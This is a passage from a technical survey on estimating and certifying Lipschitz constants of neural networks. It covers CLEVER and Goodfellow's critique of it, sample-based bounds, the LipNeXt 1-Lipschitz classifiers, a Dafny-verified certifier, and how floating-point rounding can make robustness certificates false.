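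A recurrent network that runs for $N$ steps is equivalent to an ordinary network with $N$ layers that share their weights. Hamelbeck and Schiffer applied LipSDP's slope constraints, with diagonal multipliers, to this unrolled network. They treated the initial hidden state as part of the input because controllers often restart such models and the starting state may be wrong.

Two searches gave lower bounds. Random search drew 10 million input sequences, perturbed each one slightly and recorded the largest ratio of output change to input change. Active search ran gradient ascent from five random starts, adjusting both the sequence and the perturbation to increase that ratio.

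For sequences of one step, the certified bound was less than 1 percent above the best result of active search, so the true constant lies in a narrow range between them. For longer sequences, up to 100 steps, the gap settled at about 30 percent. Hamelbeck and Schiffer attribute this gap to slack that builds up in the relaxation rather than to a weak search. This is plausible, but gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum, and without an exact value nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the relaxation and how much from the search.

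Random search did worse than active search, and the gap widened as the sequences grew longer. With three inflows per step, a sequence of 100 steps has 300 input values, and the worst case is a pair of sequences that differ only in the last few steps. Ten million random draws never came close to such a pair, so relying on them would have meant underestimating the networks' sensitivity.

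## The CLEVER score, a Lipschitz constant estimated from samples

Random search missed the worst case in recurrent networks with a few hundred inputs, and image classifiers have far more. A photograph from ImageNet, a large collection for training and testing classifiers, reaches the network as 150,528 numbers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) still proposed sampling slopes in such spaces, then using them to estimate how steep the network gets at unsampled points. They called the result CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. The verification methods of the time worked only on small networks, but CLEVER needs only gradients, which standard software computes for networks of any size.

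### From gradient norms to a score

Let $x_0$ be an image that the network assigns to class $c$, and let $j$ be another class. The margin $g(x)=f_c(x)-f_j(x)$ is the difference between the two class scores. If $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ on the ball of radius $R$ around $x_0$, no perturbation shorter than both $g(x_0)/L$ and $R$ can lift the score of $j$ above that of $c$. CLEVER replaces the unknown $L$ with an estimate:

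1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from the ball and compute the norm of the gradient of $g$ at each.
2. Keep the largest of the 1,024 norms.
3. Repeat for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper endpoint $\hat a$ as the estimate of $L$.
5. Report the score $\min(g(x_0)/\hat a,\;R)$.

The batch numbers come from the 2018 experiments, which used $R=5$ throughout. The score against all classes is the smallest result from running the procedure on each class.

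The reverse Weibull distribution comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. According to the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the maxima of ever larger independent batches settle into any distribution after rescaling, it belongs to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end:

$$G(y)=\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{c}\right]\quad\text{for } y<a,$$

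where $a$ is the endpoint, $b$ sets the scale and $c$ the shape (here $c$ is not the class). Weng and colleagues chose this family because the gradient norm of a Lipschitz function cannot exceed a finite limit. That reason is not quite sufficient, since the maxima of some bounded variables follow the Gumbel family instead. They also tested the fit, and for nearly every image a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found no significant difference between the 500 maxima and the fitted curve. But the test compares the two only where there are data, and the endpoint lies beyond the data.

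Wood and Zhang had used the same distribution in 1996 for functions of one variable, fitting it to the slopes between pairs of points. Weng and colleagues tried this on image networks and got scores far above the distances at which attacks succeeded. On one MNIST network the average score was 9.9, while an attack needed an average perturbation of 2.4. The likely reason is that the slope between nearly any two nearby points is far below the gradient norm. It equals the gradient norm times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the line joining the points. For a random direction in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, that cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{784}$, or 1/28. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) still recommends the method for estimating the constant of an unknown system from recorded data. The constant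 then helps to decide which actions are safe to try. If the estimate is too low, the controller accounts for too narrow a range of behaviour.

CLEVER's gradients avoid the problem of direction, but where they are sampled is still a problem. In $d$ dimensions, the share of a ball's volume within a fraction $t$ of its radius is $t^d$. For an MNIST digit and $R=5$, the part within half the radius holds about one part in $10^{236}$ of the volume, and the nearest of the 512,000 sampled points is typically about 4.9 from the image. The average Euclidean scores on MNIST for attacks aimed at a chosen class ranged from about 1 to 3.3, so practically none of the sampled gradients came from the region in which the score is supposed to rule out an attack. The true Lipschitz constant on the large ball would bound the gradients in that region, but an estimate from points near the ball's surface does so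 only if the network is no steeper near the ball's centre.

### Attacks and exact constants as checks

If an attack succeeds at distance 0.3, the true safe radius is at most 0.3, so any higher score is wrong for that image. Weng and colleagues compared scores with attack distances on three ImageNet networks, using the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches by optimisation for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. On ResNet-50 and MobileNet, the Euclidean score exceeded the attack distance for at most 4 percent of images. On Inception-v3, it exceeded the attack distance for 25 percent of images when the target was the class with the lowest predicted probability. They noted that the excess was fairly small in these cases.

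Their averages for smaller networks include larger errors. When the target was the runner-up class, a network with one hidden layer, trained on the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, had an average score of 0.599, while the attack succeeded at an average distance of 0.262 on the same images. For one of the MNIST networks, the average score exceeded the average attack distance whichever class was the target. The paper describes CLEVER as an estimate of a lower bound on the attack distance, but in these cases the estimate was too high to be one.

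Two years later, Jordan and Dimakis compared CLEVER with exact constants on small networks. For networks that tell the digit 1 from the digit 7, CLEVER's estimate of the constant was on average 37 percent too low. An estimate that low makes the computed radius 59 percent too large. Taking the largest of some randomly sampled gradients gave a value 42 percent too low, so CLEVER's extreme-value fit reduced the error only slightly, although it took 21 seconds instead of a third of a second. On networks trained on synthetic data with ten inputs, CLEVER's estimate was 28 percent too high, while plain sampling was 33 percent too low. Since CLEVER's estimate can be too high or too low, no fixed safety factor turns it into a bound. On the digit networks, a linear-programming relaxation of the exact method took about a quarter of a second and gave a valid upper bound that was 39 percent too high.

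### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and built a function on which the estimate fails completely. Gradient masking is any property of a model, deliberate or accidental, that makes its gradients useless to an attacker without making the model harder to fool. His example starts with an ordinary, vulnerable network $g$ and rounds each input before the network receives it:

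$$f(x)=g(h(x)),\qquad h(x)=\frac{\lceil cx\rceil}{c}.$$

Here $g$ is the whole network and $c$ is the number of steps per unit. With $c=255$, $h$ rounds to the precision of an ordinary image file, so $f$ classifies such images just as $g$ does and is about as easy to fool. But $h$ is flat except at its jumps, which a random point almost surely misses, so every sampled gradient is zero. The estimated constant $\hat a$ is then zero too, so $g(x_0)/\hat a$ is unbounded and the score takes its largest possible value, $R$.

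CLEVER is meant only for functions that have a Lipschitz constant, and a staircase has none, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. If a ramp takes up a share $s$ of each step, its slope is $1/s$. The ramps have to be extremely narrow for CLEVER's sampling to miss them, because each sample of an MNIST digit has 784 pixels that could land on one, and the full procedure gives about 400 million such chances. With $s = 10^{-10}$, the function's Lipschitz constant is around $10^{10}$ times that of $g$, and there is about a 96 percent chance that no pixel ever lands on a ramp. A sound method would certify a radius close to zero, which is valid but useless, while CLEVER would report a radius of 5.

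Goodfellow pointed out that computers produce effects similar to these narrow ramps without anyone designing them. Rounding makes all computed functions change in small jumps. A sigmoid unit's output levels off for large inputs, and its computed slope can round to exactly zero. Earlier researchers had already found that this interfered with attacks used to test robustness. Someone who gets a high CLEVER score cannot tell from it whether the network is robust or its gradients have vanished.

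### What the reply answers

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, answered that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its inputs. A designer who knows about the rounding step can use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which applies $h$ when computing the output but treats it as the identity function when computing the gradient. Because $h(x)$ is close to $x$, this restores gradients similar to those of the network without rounding.

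They tested this on DenseNet-121, a 121-layer ImageNet classifier, by adding two transformations that mask gradients, a cut from 8 bits to 3 in each colour channel and JPEG compression. The transformed networks scored 19 to 28 percent lower than the untransformed one, whereas they should have scored higher if masking still inflated the score. For the runner-up class, the average score fell from 0.142 to 0.102 with fewer bits and to 0.115 with compression, while the attack distance for the untransformed network averaged 0.206.

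This settles the staircase example when the user knows the staircase is there, but it does not answer Goodfellow's point about silent failures, where the user has not noticed the masking. Weng and colleagues say that they avoid the familiar problem of the final softmax levelling off by computing gradients before it, and that samples spread over a ball should escape a small masked region. Neither measure helps when a unit in the middle of the network has levelled off across the whole ball.

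The approximation also changes which function the score describes. Reducing pixel values from 8 bits to 3 leaves 32 unchanged but turns 31 into 0, so a change of one unit in the image can become a change of 32 units in the network's input. The gradients of the unrounded network do not reflect this jump, so the score no longer estimates a safe radius for the system with rounding. It measures what Weng and colleagues call intrinsic robustness, which is worth knowing, but no theorem connects it to the deployed classifier.

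The same paper introduced a second-order score for smooth networks. It uses the gradient norm $b$ at the image itself, which one can compute exactly, and the largest norm $a$ of the matrix of second derivatives in the ball. At distance $r$ the margin is at least

$$g(x_0)-br-\tfrac12ar^2,$$

and the certified radius would be the $r$ at which this reaches zero, or $R$ if that is smaller. But $a$ is again a maximum over a region, and the method again estimates it by sampling and fitting. On a CIFAR-10 network with the least likely class as the target, the older score averaged 0.057 and the new one 0.051, against an attack distance of 0.310. Agreement between two estimates that rely on the same kind of sampling is weak evidence that either is a bound.

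### Why samples cannot bound the constant from above

Fitting a curve to the samples cannot rule out a bump steeper than the estimate between the measured points, because a function with such a bump would have produced the same data and therefore the same estimate. A trained network's weights do bound how steep the bump can be, but using that bound requires analysing the weights, as LipSDP and the exact methods do.

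The chance of missing a steep region is easy to work out. If the region fills one part in 10,000 of the domain, a uniform sample misses it with probability 0.9999, and 1,000 independent samples all miss it with probability

$$0.9999^{1000}\approx 0.905.$$

It takes about 30,000 samples to bring the chance of missing the region down to 5 percent, and you can only calculate that number if you know how large the region is. CLEVER's 512,000 samples would almost certainly hit a region of this size, but they would miss a region that fills one ten-millionth of the volume about 95 percent of the time.

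Fitting a distribution does not help if every sample misses a steep region. If the slope is at most 1 outside the region and 100 inside it, all 500 batch maxima are at most 1, and the fitted endpoint will usually be near 1. The fit can still easily pass the goodness-of-fit test. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is consistent with this because it describes the limit as batches grow, and large enough batches would hit the region.

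### What 13,800 clean tests support

Samples can still limit how common violations are, and the earlier example of 1,000 clean pairs follows from a general rule. If more than a share $\varepsilon$ of pairs violated a bound fixed in advance, the chance of $n$ independent tests without a violation would be below $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. For this to be no more than $\delta$, it is enough that

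$$n\ge\frac1\varepsilon\ln\frac1\delta.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 percent and $\delta$ at one in a million, $n$ is about 13,800. So 13,800 independent tests without a failure give 99.9999 percent confidence that at most 0.1 percent of such pairs violate the bound. Lowering $\delta$ to one in a trillion only doubles $n$, but dividing $\varepsilon$ by ten multiplies $n$ by ten.

The formula does not include the number of input dimensions because it bounds only the share of violations, not the Lipschitz constant. A steep region of negligible probability hardly affects that share. Goodfellow's function with narrow ramps would pass 13,800 gradient checks drawn at random from the ball, even against a proposed bound of 1. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) uses the same formula and concludes that, with enough data, an estimated constant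 is close to the true one with high probability. That conclusion does not follow without a further assumption about the size of the violations.

If each test perturbs an image once at random, the result covers only random perturbations, and almost every image could still have a harmful perturbation nearby. To support a claim about the worst case near an image, each test has to prove a local bound for that image by one of the certified methods. The 13,800 results would then show that at most 0.1 percent of images from that source lack such a bound.

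The guarantee does not hold against an adversary, who can choose inputs, because the 0.1 percent refers to inputs drawn at random. If a violating pair exists, someone who can compute gradients may find it by climbing towards steeper slopes and can then submit it every time, making the violation rate for that user 100 percent. An accidental shift in the inputs has a similar but milder effect. If no kind of input is more than ten times as common in deployment as in testing, the violating share can rise to at most 1 percent. Without such a limit, it can rise as high as 100 percent, since a new camera or a new group of users may supply mostly inputs that were rare in the tests.

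*Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues) defines a version of the Lipschitz property that depends on the input distribution. A network satisfies it if, given that two random inputs are at most $r$ apart, their outputs are at most $k$ times as far apart as the inputs with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The paper's algorithm, PROLIP, is a building block for proving this without sampling. It assumes that a second network generates the inputs from normally distributed random numbers, and it analyzes one box of those numbers at a time. For each box, it computes a region containing every input the box can generate, an upper bound on the original network's Lipschitz constant in that region, and the probability of the box. Adding up the probabilities of the boxes with a small enough bound gives a proved lower limit on how often the property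 holds. This removes the sampling error, but the proof applies to inputs from the generating network, and real inputs may differ.

### How many samples an estimate needs

With assumptions about the function, one can ask how many samples bring an estimate close to the constant. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) bounds the probability that the steepest slope among $n$ uniformly drawn points misses the true constant by more than a tolerance $\delta$. The bound has the form

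$$3\exp\!\left(-n\kappa\,\delta^{2d-1}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $\kappa$ depends only on $d$. The exponent is large because two sampled points must both fall near the steepest place and must also line up with the steepest direction. To halve the tolerance at the same failure probability, one needs $2^{2d-1}$ times as many samples. With two inputs that is a factor of 8, and with ten it is about 524,000.

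This guarantee covers one method, and another might need fewer samples. In *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023) derived lower bounds on the number of samples any method needs, with exact or noisy measurements. They also proposed an estimator based on least-squares regression and proved that the number of samples it needs grows at the best possible rate for exact measurements and for Gaussian noise. No other estimator can therefore improve on those rates under the same assumptions, but one that uses more knowledge of the function, such as a network's weights, could do better.

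More recent estimators are designed to take samples where they are most useful. In *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025) divide the input space into boxes and repeatedly sample from the box with the highest index. A box's index is the largest slope found in it so far plus a bonus, which is larger when the slopes vary more and when the box has fewer samples. The algorithm occasionally splits the box with the highest index in half. The estimate converges to the true constant as the number of samples grows, but it is a lower bound for any finite number of samples.

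In their tests on small networks, the adaptive search found larger slopes than uniform sampling with the same number of evaluations. Within 60 seconds it could handle networks with 11 hidden layers, compared with 9 for LipSDP and 3 for the exact method LipMIP. They present the looseness of LipSDP as an advantage for their method, since on one large MNIST network its bound was at least 356 percent above their estimate. But LipSDP gives an upper bound and their method a lower one, and the unknown exact constant could lie anywhere between the two. High dimension also weakens the adaptive search, because the number of evaluations between cuts grows exponentially. With the settings of one of their experiments, 60,000 evaluations allow 15 cuts, which for an MNIST digit would leave at least 769 of the 784 pixels undivided.

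In *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, Keslin (2026) estimates the Lipschitz constant of noisy simulations, where repeated runs at the same setting give different results. For each candidate constant, he tests whether some function with that constant or a smaller one comes close enough to the average result at each setting. The estimate is the smallest candidate that passes. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, it lies below the true constant. Keslin also proves that it converges to the true constant as the number of sampled settings grows, if the noise is normal and some other conditions hold.

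Despite the title, this is a lower confidence bound, and Keslin says that an upper one is impossible unless every setting has been sampled. He then suggests that a large $\alpha$ makes the estimate overshoot more often, so that it can serve "in some sense" as an upper bound. The guarantee does not support this use. At $\alpha=0.95$, it means only that the estimate is below the true constant at least 5 percent of the time, and the estimate could be below it the other 95 percent of the time too. Even with $\alpha$ close to 1, the estimate cannot exceed the steepest slope between two of the measured averages, so a steep region between the sampled settings has no effect on it.

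## Image classifiers with a built-in bound, and the arithmetic they run in

Some image classifiers are designed with a fixed bound on their Lipschitz constant, so the constant doesn't have to be estimated. The bound is usually 1 in the Euclidean norm, and a classifier that meets it is called a 1-Lipschitz network. Each layer has a constant of at most 1, so the product of the layer constants is also at most 1, whatever the trained weights are. Certifying an image then takes one run of the network and one division. The proof behind the certificate assumes that the network computes with real numbers, but computers round their results.

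### Layers that preserve length

Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm brings every layer's Lipschitz constant to 1. But the resulting matrix preserves length in only one or a few directions and shrinks vectors in the others. After thirty layers, most differences between images have nearly vanished, so the network has trouble telling the images apart. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector.

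The activation function should preserve length too. The ReLU sends every negative number to zero, which erases any difference between two negative inputs. The absolute value has slope 1 or $-1$ everywhere except at zero, so small changes keep their length. Sorting pairs of entries has the same property.

A stack of such layers has an orthogonal Jacobian at almost every input, so its true Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, the same as the layer product. This is the main advantage over ReLU networks, where the layer product was twice the true constant for a network of two neurons.

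### From the margin to a certified radius

A classifier produces one score per class, called a logit. Suppose the winning class has the logit 2.1 and the runner-up 1.3, a margin of 0.8. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the vector of logits moves no further than the image does. The shortest movement that closes the margin lowers the winner by 0.4 and raises the runner-up by 0.4, and its length is $\sqrt{0.4^2+0.4^2}$. No perturbation of the image shorter than that can change the predicted class, so the certified radius is

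$$\frac{0.8}{\sqrt2}\approx 0.57.$$

All other classes are further behind and would need a longer perturbation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.57 could change a single colour value by 144 of its 255 levels, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 2.6 levels each.

The divisor $\sqrt2$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of the margin. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, use a more general bound for ReLU networks. They multiply the spectral norms of all layers but the last by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix. If the earlier norms are 1 and the two rows are perpendicular unit vectors, the bound is again $\sqrt2$.

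### How LipNeXt keeps its matrices orthogonal

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled a 1-Lipschitz classifier to two billion parameters. Most earlier models of this kind had fewer than 250 million, partly because training orthogonal matrices takes a lot of computation. An ordinary gradient step adds a small matrix to the weights, and the sum is generally no longer orthogonal. Many earlier designs therefore trained a different matrix and computed an orthogonal one from it at every step, for example with the Cayley transform.

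LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrix $W$ itself and updates it by multiplication, replacing $W$ with $W\exp(A)$. Here $A$ is a small skew-symmetric matrix computed from the gradient. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices. Computing a matrix exponential takes a lot of time, but large models train with small steps, so the first few terms of its series are nearly enough. With three terms the error is easy to work out:

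$$\left(I+A+\tfrac12A^2\right)^\top\left(I+A+\tfrac12A^2\right)=I+\tfrac14A^4.$$

LipNeXt stops at three terms only when the Frobenius norm of $A$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05. One step then stretches the matrix by less than one part in a million.

These errors accumulate. After a thousand steps the excess could approach 0.1 percent. A model with 32 blocks applies 96 such matrices in a row, because each block has two and uses one of them twice. If all 96 were 0.1 percent too large, the layer product would be 1.10, and a radius certified using a product of 1 could be 10 percent too large. To prevent this, LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every pass through the training data. The finished weights contain only the rounding error of the last correction.

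### Shifts, absolute values and pooling

Each block must also combine information from neighbouring positions in the image. Most image networks do this with convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights, the kernel, over the image. LipNeXt instead shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, a sixteenth of all channels in each of four directions, and values that leave at one edge return at the opposite edge. This only rearranges the numbers, so it preserves length. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0 to 62.2 percent.

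Hu and colleagues state a theorem that the only length-preserving convolutions of a single channel with wrap-around edges are shifts, possibly with a change of sign. Their proof has a gap, and the theorem fails when the kernel is as wide as the image. For example, on an image three pixels wide, a kernel with the row $(\tfrac23,\tfrac23,-\tfrac13)$ and zeros elsewhere also preserves length. The theorem holds for small kernels on larger images. The certificate needs only the easier fact that shifts preserve length.

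After the shift, the block multiplies by its second orthogonal matrix, adds a bias and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. A final pooling step reduces each channel to the Euclidean length of its values over the whole image. This step has Lipschitz constant 1 because a change to a vector alters its length by at most the size of the change. Hu and colleagues leave out attention, the central operation of transformers, because it has no straightforward Lipschitz bound.

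### What LipNeXt certifies

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 in percent, with two earlier 1-Lipschitz models for comparison. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
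|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt with synthetic images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The radii are small. A perturbation of length 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph, changes each colour value by about two thirds of one level. The larger of the two models trained on CIFAR-10 alone is more accurate than the smaller one but certifies fewer images at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset, and adding images from a generative model to the training data raised all four figures.

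On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt model has a clean accuracy of 57.0 percent and a certified robust accuracy of 41.2 percent at radius 36/255. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, reached a certified robust accuracy of 37.6 percent, or 40.7 percent with synthetic training images, which LipNeXt did not use here. LipNeXt therefore beats the best earlier result by 0.5 percentage points.

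The lead is clearer at radius 1, where a separately trained LipNeXt certifies 22.4 percent of the images, compared with 14.2 percent for the earlier LiResNet. Radius 1 is the usual test for randomized smoothing, a rival method that classifies thousands of noisy copies of each image and gives certificates that hold only with high probability. Doubling LipNeXt to two billion parameters added only 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255.

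Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt only with other Lipschitz models, which doesn't show how much the constraint reduces accuracy. ResNet-50, an ordinary network from 2015 with about 25 million parameters, typically classifies about 76 percent of ImageNet images correctly. LipNeXt has about 80 times as many parameters and is 19 points less accurate, or 35 points less when trained for radius 1. The comparison is rough because the training methods differ. The loss of accuracy also depends on the task. On handwritten digits, Tobler and colleagues got 98.4 percent accuracy from a network trained for certification and 98.45 percent from an ordinary one.

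### Spectral norms from below and from above

In a network without orthogonal matrices, the certifier has to compute the spectral norms, and an error in them invalidates every certificate. The usual method, power iteration, approaches the norm of a matrix $M$ from below, because its estimate $\|Mv\|/\|v\|$ is how much $M$ stretches just one trial vector $v$.

The matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has norm 2. Starting from $(1,1)$, power iteration gives successive estimates of this norm of 1.581, 1.955 and 1.997. If it happens to start from $(0,1)$, every estimate is 1.

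Gram iteration works on the matrix instead of a vector. It sets $M_0=M$ and $M_{k+1}=M_k^\top M_k$, which squares the spectral norm at each step. The spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm, so for every $n$

$$\|M\|\le\|M_n\|_F^{1/2^n}.$$

For the same matrix, successive steps of Gram iteration give bounds of 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001. The result is a valid upper bound at every step, which is why only Gram iteration is safe for a certificate.

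It also becomes accurate quickly. The Frobenius norm of a matrix of rank $r$ is at most $\sqrt r$ times its spectral norm, and after $n$ iterations the repeated roots reduce that factor to $r^{1/2^{n+1}}$. For a matrix with 512 rows, 12 iterations reduce the largest possible overestimate from a factor of 22.6 to less than 0.1 percent.

### A verified certifier, and three faults in an earlier one

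Tobler and colleagues examined a widely cited certifier by Klas Leino and colleagues and found three ways to make it certify something false.

The first was a bug in its power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero when rescaling the trial vector, the code added $10^{-9}$ to the vector's length. When the weights are very small, the vector is shorter than $10^{-9}$, and the estimate falls far below the true norm. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the function unchanged. The certifier then reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42 percent at radius 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

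Another bug made the certifier declare an output robust at every radius when all its logits were equal, although the smallest change can decide the class when logits are tied. Tobler and colleagues could find inputs with tied logits by gradient descent. In the third bug, rounding made the computed Lipschitz constants zero when weights were near $10^{-38}$, about the smallest size that the float32 number format stores at full precision. These bugs appear only with unusual weights or inputs, but an adversary who supplies the model or chooses the images can produce them.

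Tobler and colleagues then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks a program against a mathematical specification. The specification is that whenever the program outputs "certified", every input within the stated radius receives the same class. The program computes with exact fractions, so its arithmetic has no accidental rounding. During Gram iteration, it truncates numbers to 16 decimal places to keep them short and adds a bound on the amount removed. It computes square roots with Heron's method, which approaches the root from above. The proof takes some standard facts of linear algebra as axioms, including the two that Gram iteration relies on.

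At a radius of 0.3, the verified program certified 95.74 percent of the MNIST test images, compared with 95.76 percent for Leino's code on the same network. Attacks showed that at most about 97.5 percent of the images were robust, so the bound is fairly tight. The main drawback was the time needed to compute the spectral norms, which was 17 minutes for MNIST and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. This computation is needed only once per network, and each image then takes about 8 milliseconds.

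The Dafny specification describes a network that computes with real numbers. Tobler and colleagues point out that actual networks use floating-point numbers, but they do not account for the difference.

### Why a rounded network has no useful Lipschitz constant

Float32 keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. The function $(x+1)-1$ has Lipschitz constant 1 in real arithmetic. In float32, the sum $x+1$ rounds to 1 for every positive $x$ up to $2^{-24}$, so the result is 0. The next input above $2^{-24}$ is only $2^{-47}$ larger, but its sum rounds up and the result is $2^{-23}$, so the output changes by about 17 million times as much as the input.

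Rounding turns the function into a staircase, like the one Goodfellow built to defeat CLEVER. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) concludes that running a network in floating point destroys the Lipschitz property, since rounding can put a fixed gap between the outputs for two almost identical inputs. Strictly, the ratio of output change to input change still has a maximum, since a float32 input can take only finitely many values, but a constant of 17 million would certify nothing useful.

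A certificate that assumes real arithmetic might still hold in practice, because the layer product usually overestimates the true Lipschitz constant and this slack could cover the rounding. Murray, a co-author of the Dafny certifier, tested that idea on the certifier's results for its three image networks, which classify MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. He looked for pairs of inputs within a certified radius of each other that the float32 network puts in different classes.

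Murray started each search from a test image, used a standard attack to move it into another class, and then narrowed in on the boundary between the two classes. He found counterexamples for all three networks, stopping after 30 for each, and confirmed every pair in exact arithmetic. The radii ranged from about $4\times10^{-8}$ to $2\times10^{-6}$, far too small to matter for images. They grow as the arithmetic becomes less precise, and in float16 counterexamples appeared at radii from $4\times10^{-4}$ to $9\times10^{-3}$.

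Murray also attacked the certified test images themselves at the radii normally used for these networks (0.3, 0.25 and 0.141), this time requiring both images to have ordinary 8-bit pixel values. He found no counterexample on any of the three naturally trained networks. The search can miss some, but the result also makes sense because most test images pass the check by a comfortable margin and rounding errors in these networks are tiny.

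The certifier does not check that rounding errors are tiny, and Murray showed how an adversary could exploit this. He added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and a compensating bias to the output layer. In real arithmetic the two practically cancel. But float32 numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding the first bias rounds away much of the detail in the signal, and the compensating bias does not restore it. Rounding errors in the output grow about a millionfold.

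The altered network still classifies 98.33 percent of the test images correctly, down from 98.40 percent. The certifier's Lipschitz bounds do not depend on the biases, so the change barely affects its results, and it certifies 9,549 of the 10,000 images at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classifies differently, which makes those certificates false. The same alteration gave 204 false certificates for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10. These counts are lower bounds because the search was incomplete. In real arithmetic, the altered and unaltered networks are almost identical, so no certifier that assumes real arithmetic can distinguish them.

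### A separate allowance for rounding

Murray's repair keeps the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the real-arithmetic margin and handles rounding separately. Let $\hat m(x)$ be the margin that the float32 network computes for image $x$. Let $E_x$ be a bound on the rounding error of that margin, and $E_\varepsilon$ a bound that holds for every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The image passes if, for every competing class,

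$$\hat m(x)-L\varepsilon-E_x-E_\varepsilon>0.$$

Rounding enters twice because the computed margin can differ from the real-valued margin both at $x$ and at the perturbed image. The Lipschitz constant bounds only the change in the real-valued margin between the two images. In the earlier example, with a margin of 0.8, $L=\sqrt2$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, that change is at most 0.707, which leaves 0.093 for the two rounding errors combined.

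To find the error bounds, Murray follows the error through the network. Let $D_\ell$ bound the error after layer $\ell$. In a network without biases it grows approximately as

$$D_\ell\approx\|W_\ell\|\,D_{\ell-1}+(n_\ell+1)\,u\,\big\|\,|W_\ell|\,\big\|\,r_{\ell-1}.$$

The first term is the error from earlier layers, stretched by this layer. The second is the new rounding error. Here $n_\ell$ is the number of products in each sum, $u$ is the largest relative error of one operation ($2^{-24}$ in float32), $|W_\ell|$ is the matrix of absolute values of the weights, and $r_{\ell-1}$ bounds the length of the layer's input. The method also checks that no number can overflow the format, since the error formulas hold only without overflow.

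The spectral norms are computed by Gram iteration in float64, which keeps 53 binary digits, and the rounding error has a proved bound. Computing the norms for the CIFAR-10 network took 19.5 seconds instead of many hours.

The new check rejected every counterexample from Murray's searches, including all 598 false certificates on the altered networks. It certifies nothing on those networks at the usual radii. The table shows how much the check reduces certification on unaltered networks. Each figure is the percentage of test inputs certified, whether or not the network classifies them correctly.

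| Task | Radius | Real arithmetic | Float32 | Float32 with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS, particle-physics measurements | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes of characters | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes of characters | 0.3 | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

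Allowing for rounding error removes few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where it removes more than half. The difference comes from the images rather than the network size, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses about one point. Rounding error grows with the length of the input vector, while the Lipschitz term grows with the radius. A CIFAR-10 image vector is about 207 times as long as the radius, and an EMNIST vector only 35 times. On CIFAR-10, the allowance for rounding is on average slightly larger than the Lipschitz term.

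Most of that allowance covers errors that do not occur. For the last column, Murray also runs the network on each image in float64. The difference between the two runs, plus a very small bound on the float64 error, is an upper limit on the actual rounding error at that image. The float64 run also measures the lengths of the vectors inside the network, which gives smaller values of $r_\ell$. These measurements can be part of a valid proof because a theorem bounds their error, which is not true of the sampled slopes behind a CLEVER score.

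### What Murray's proof leaves to trust

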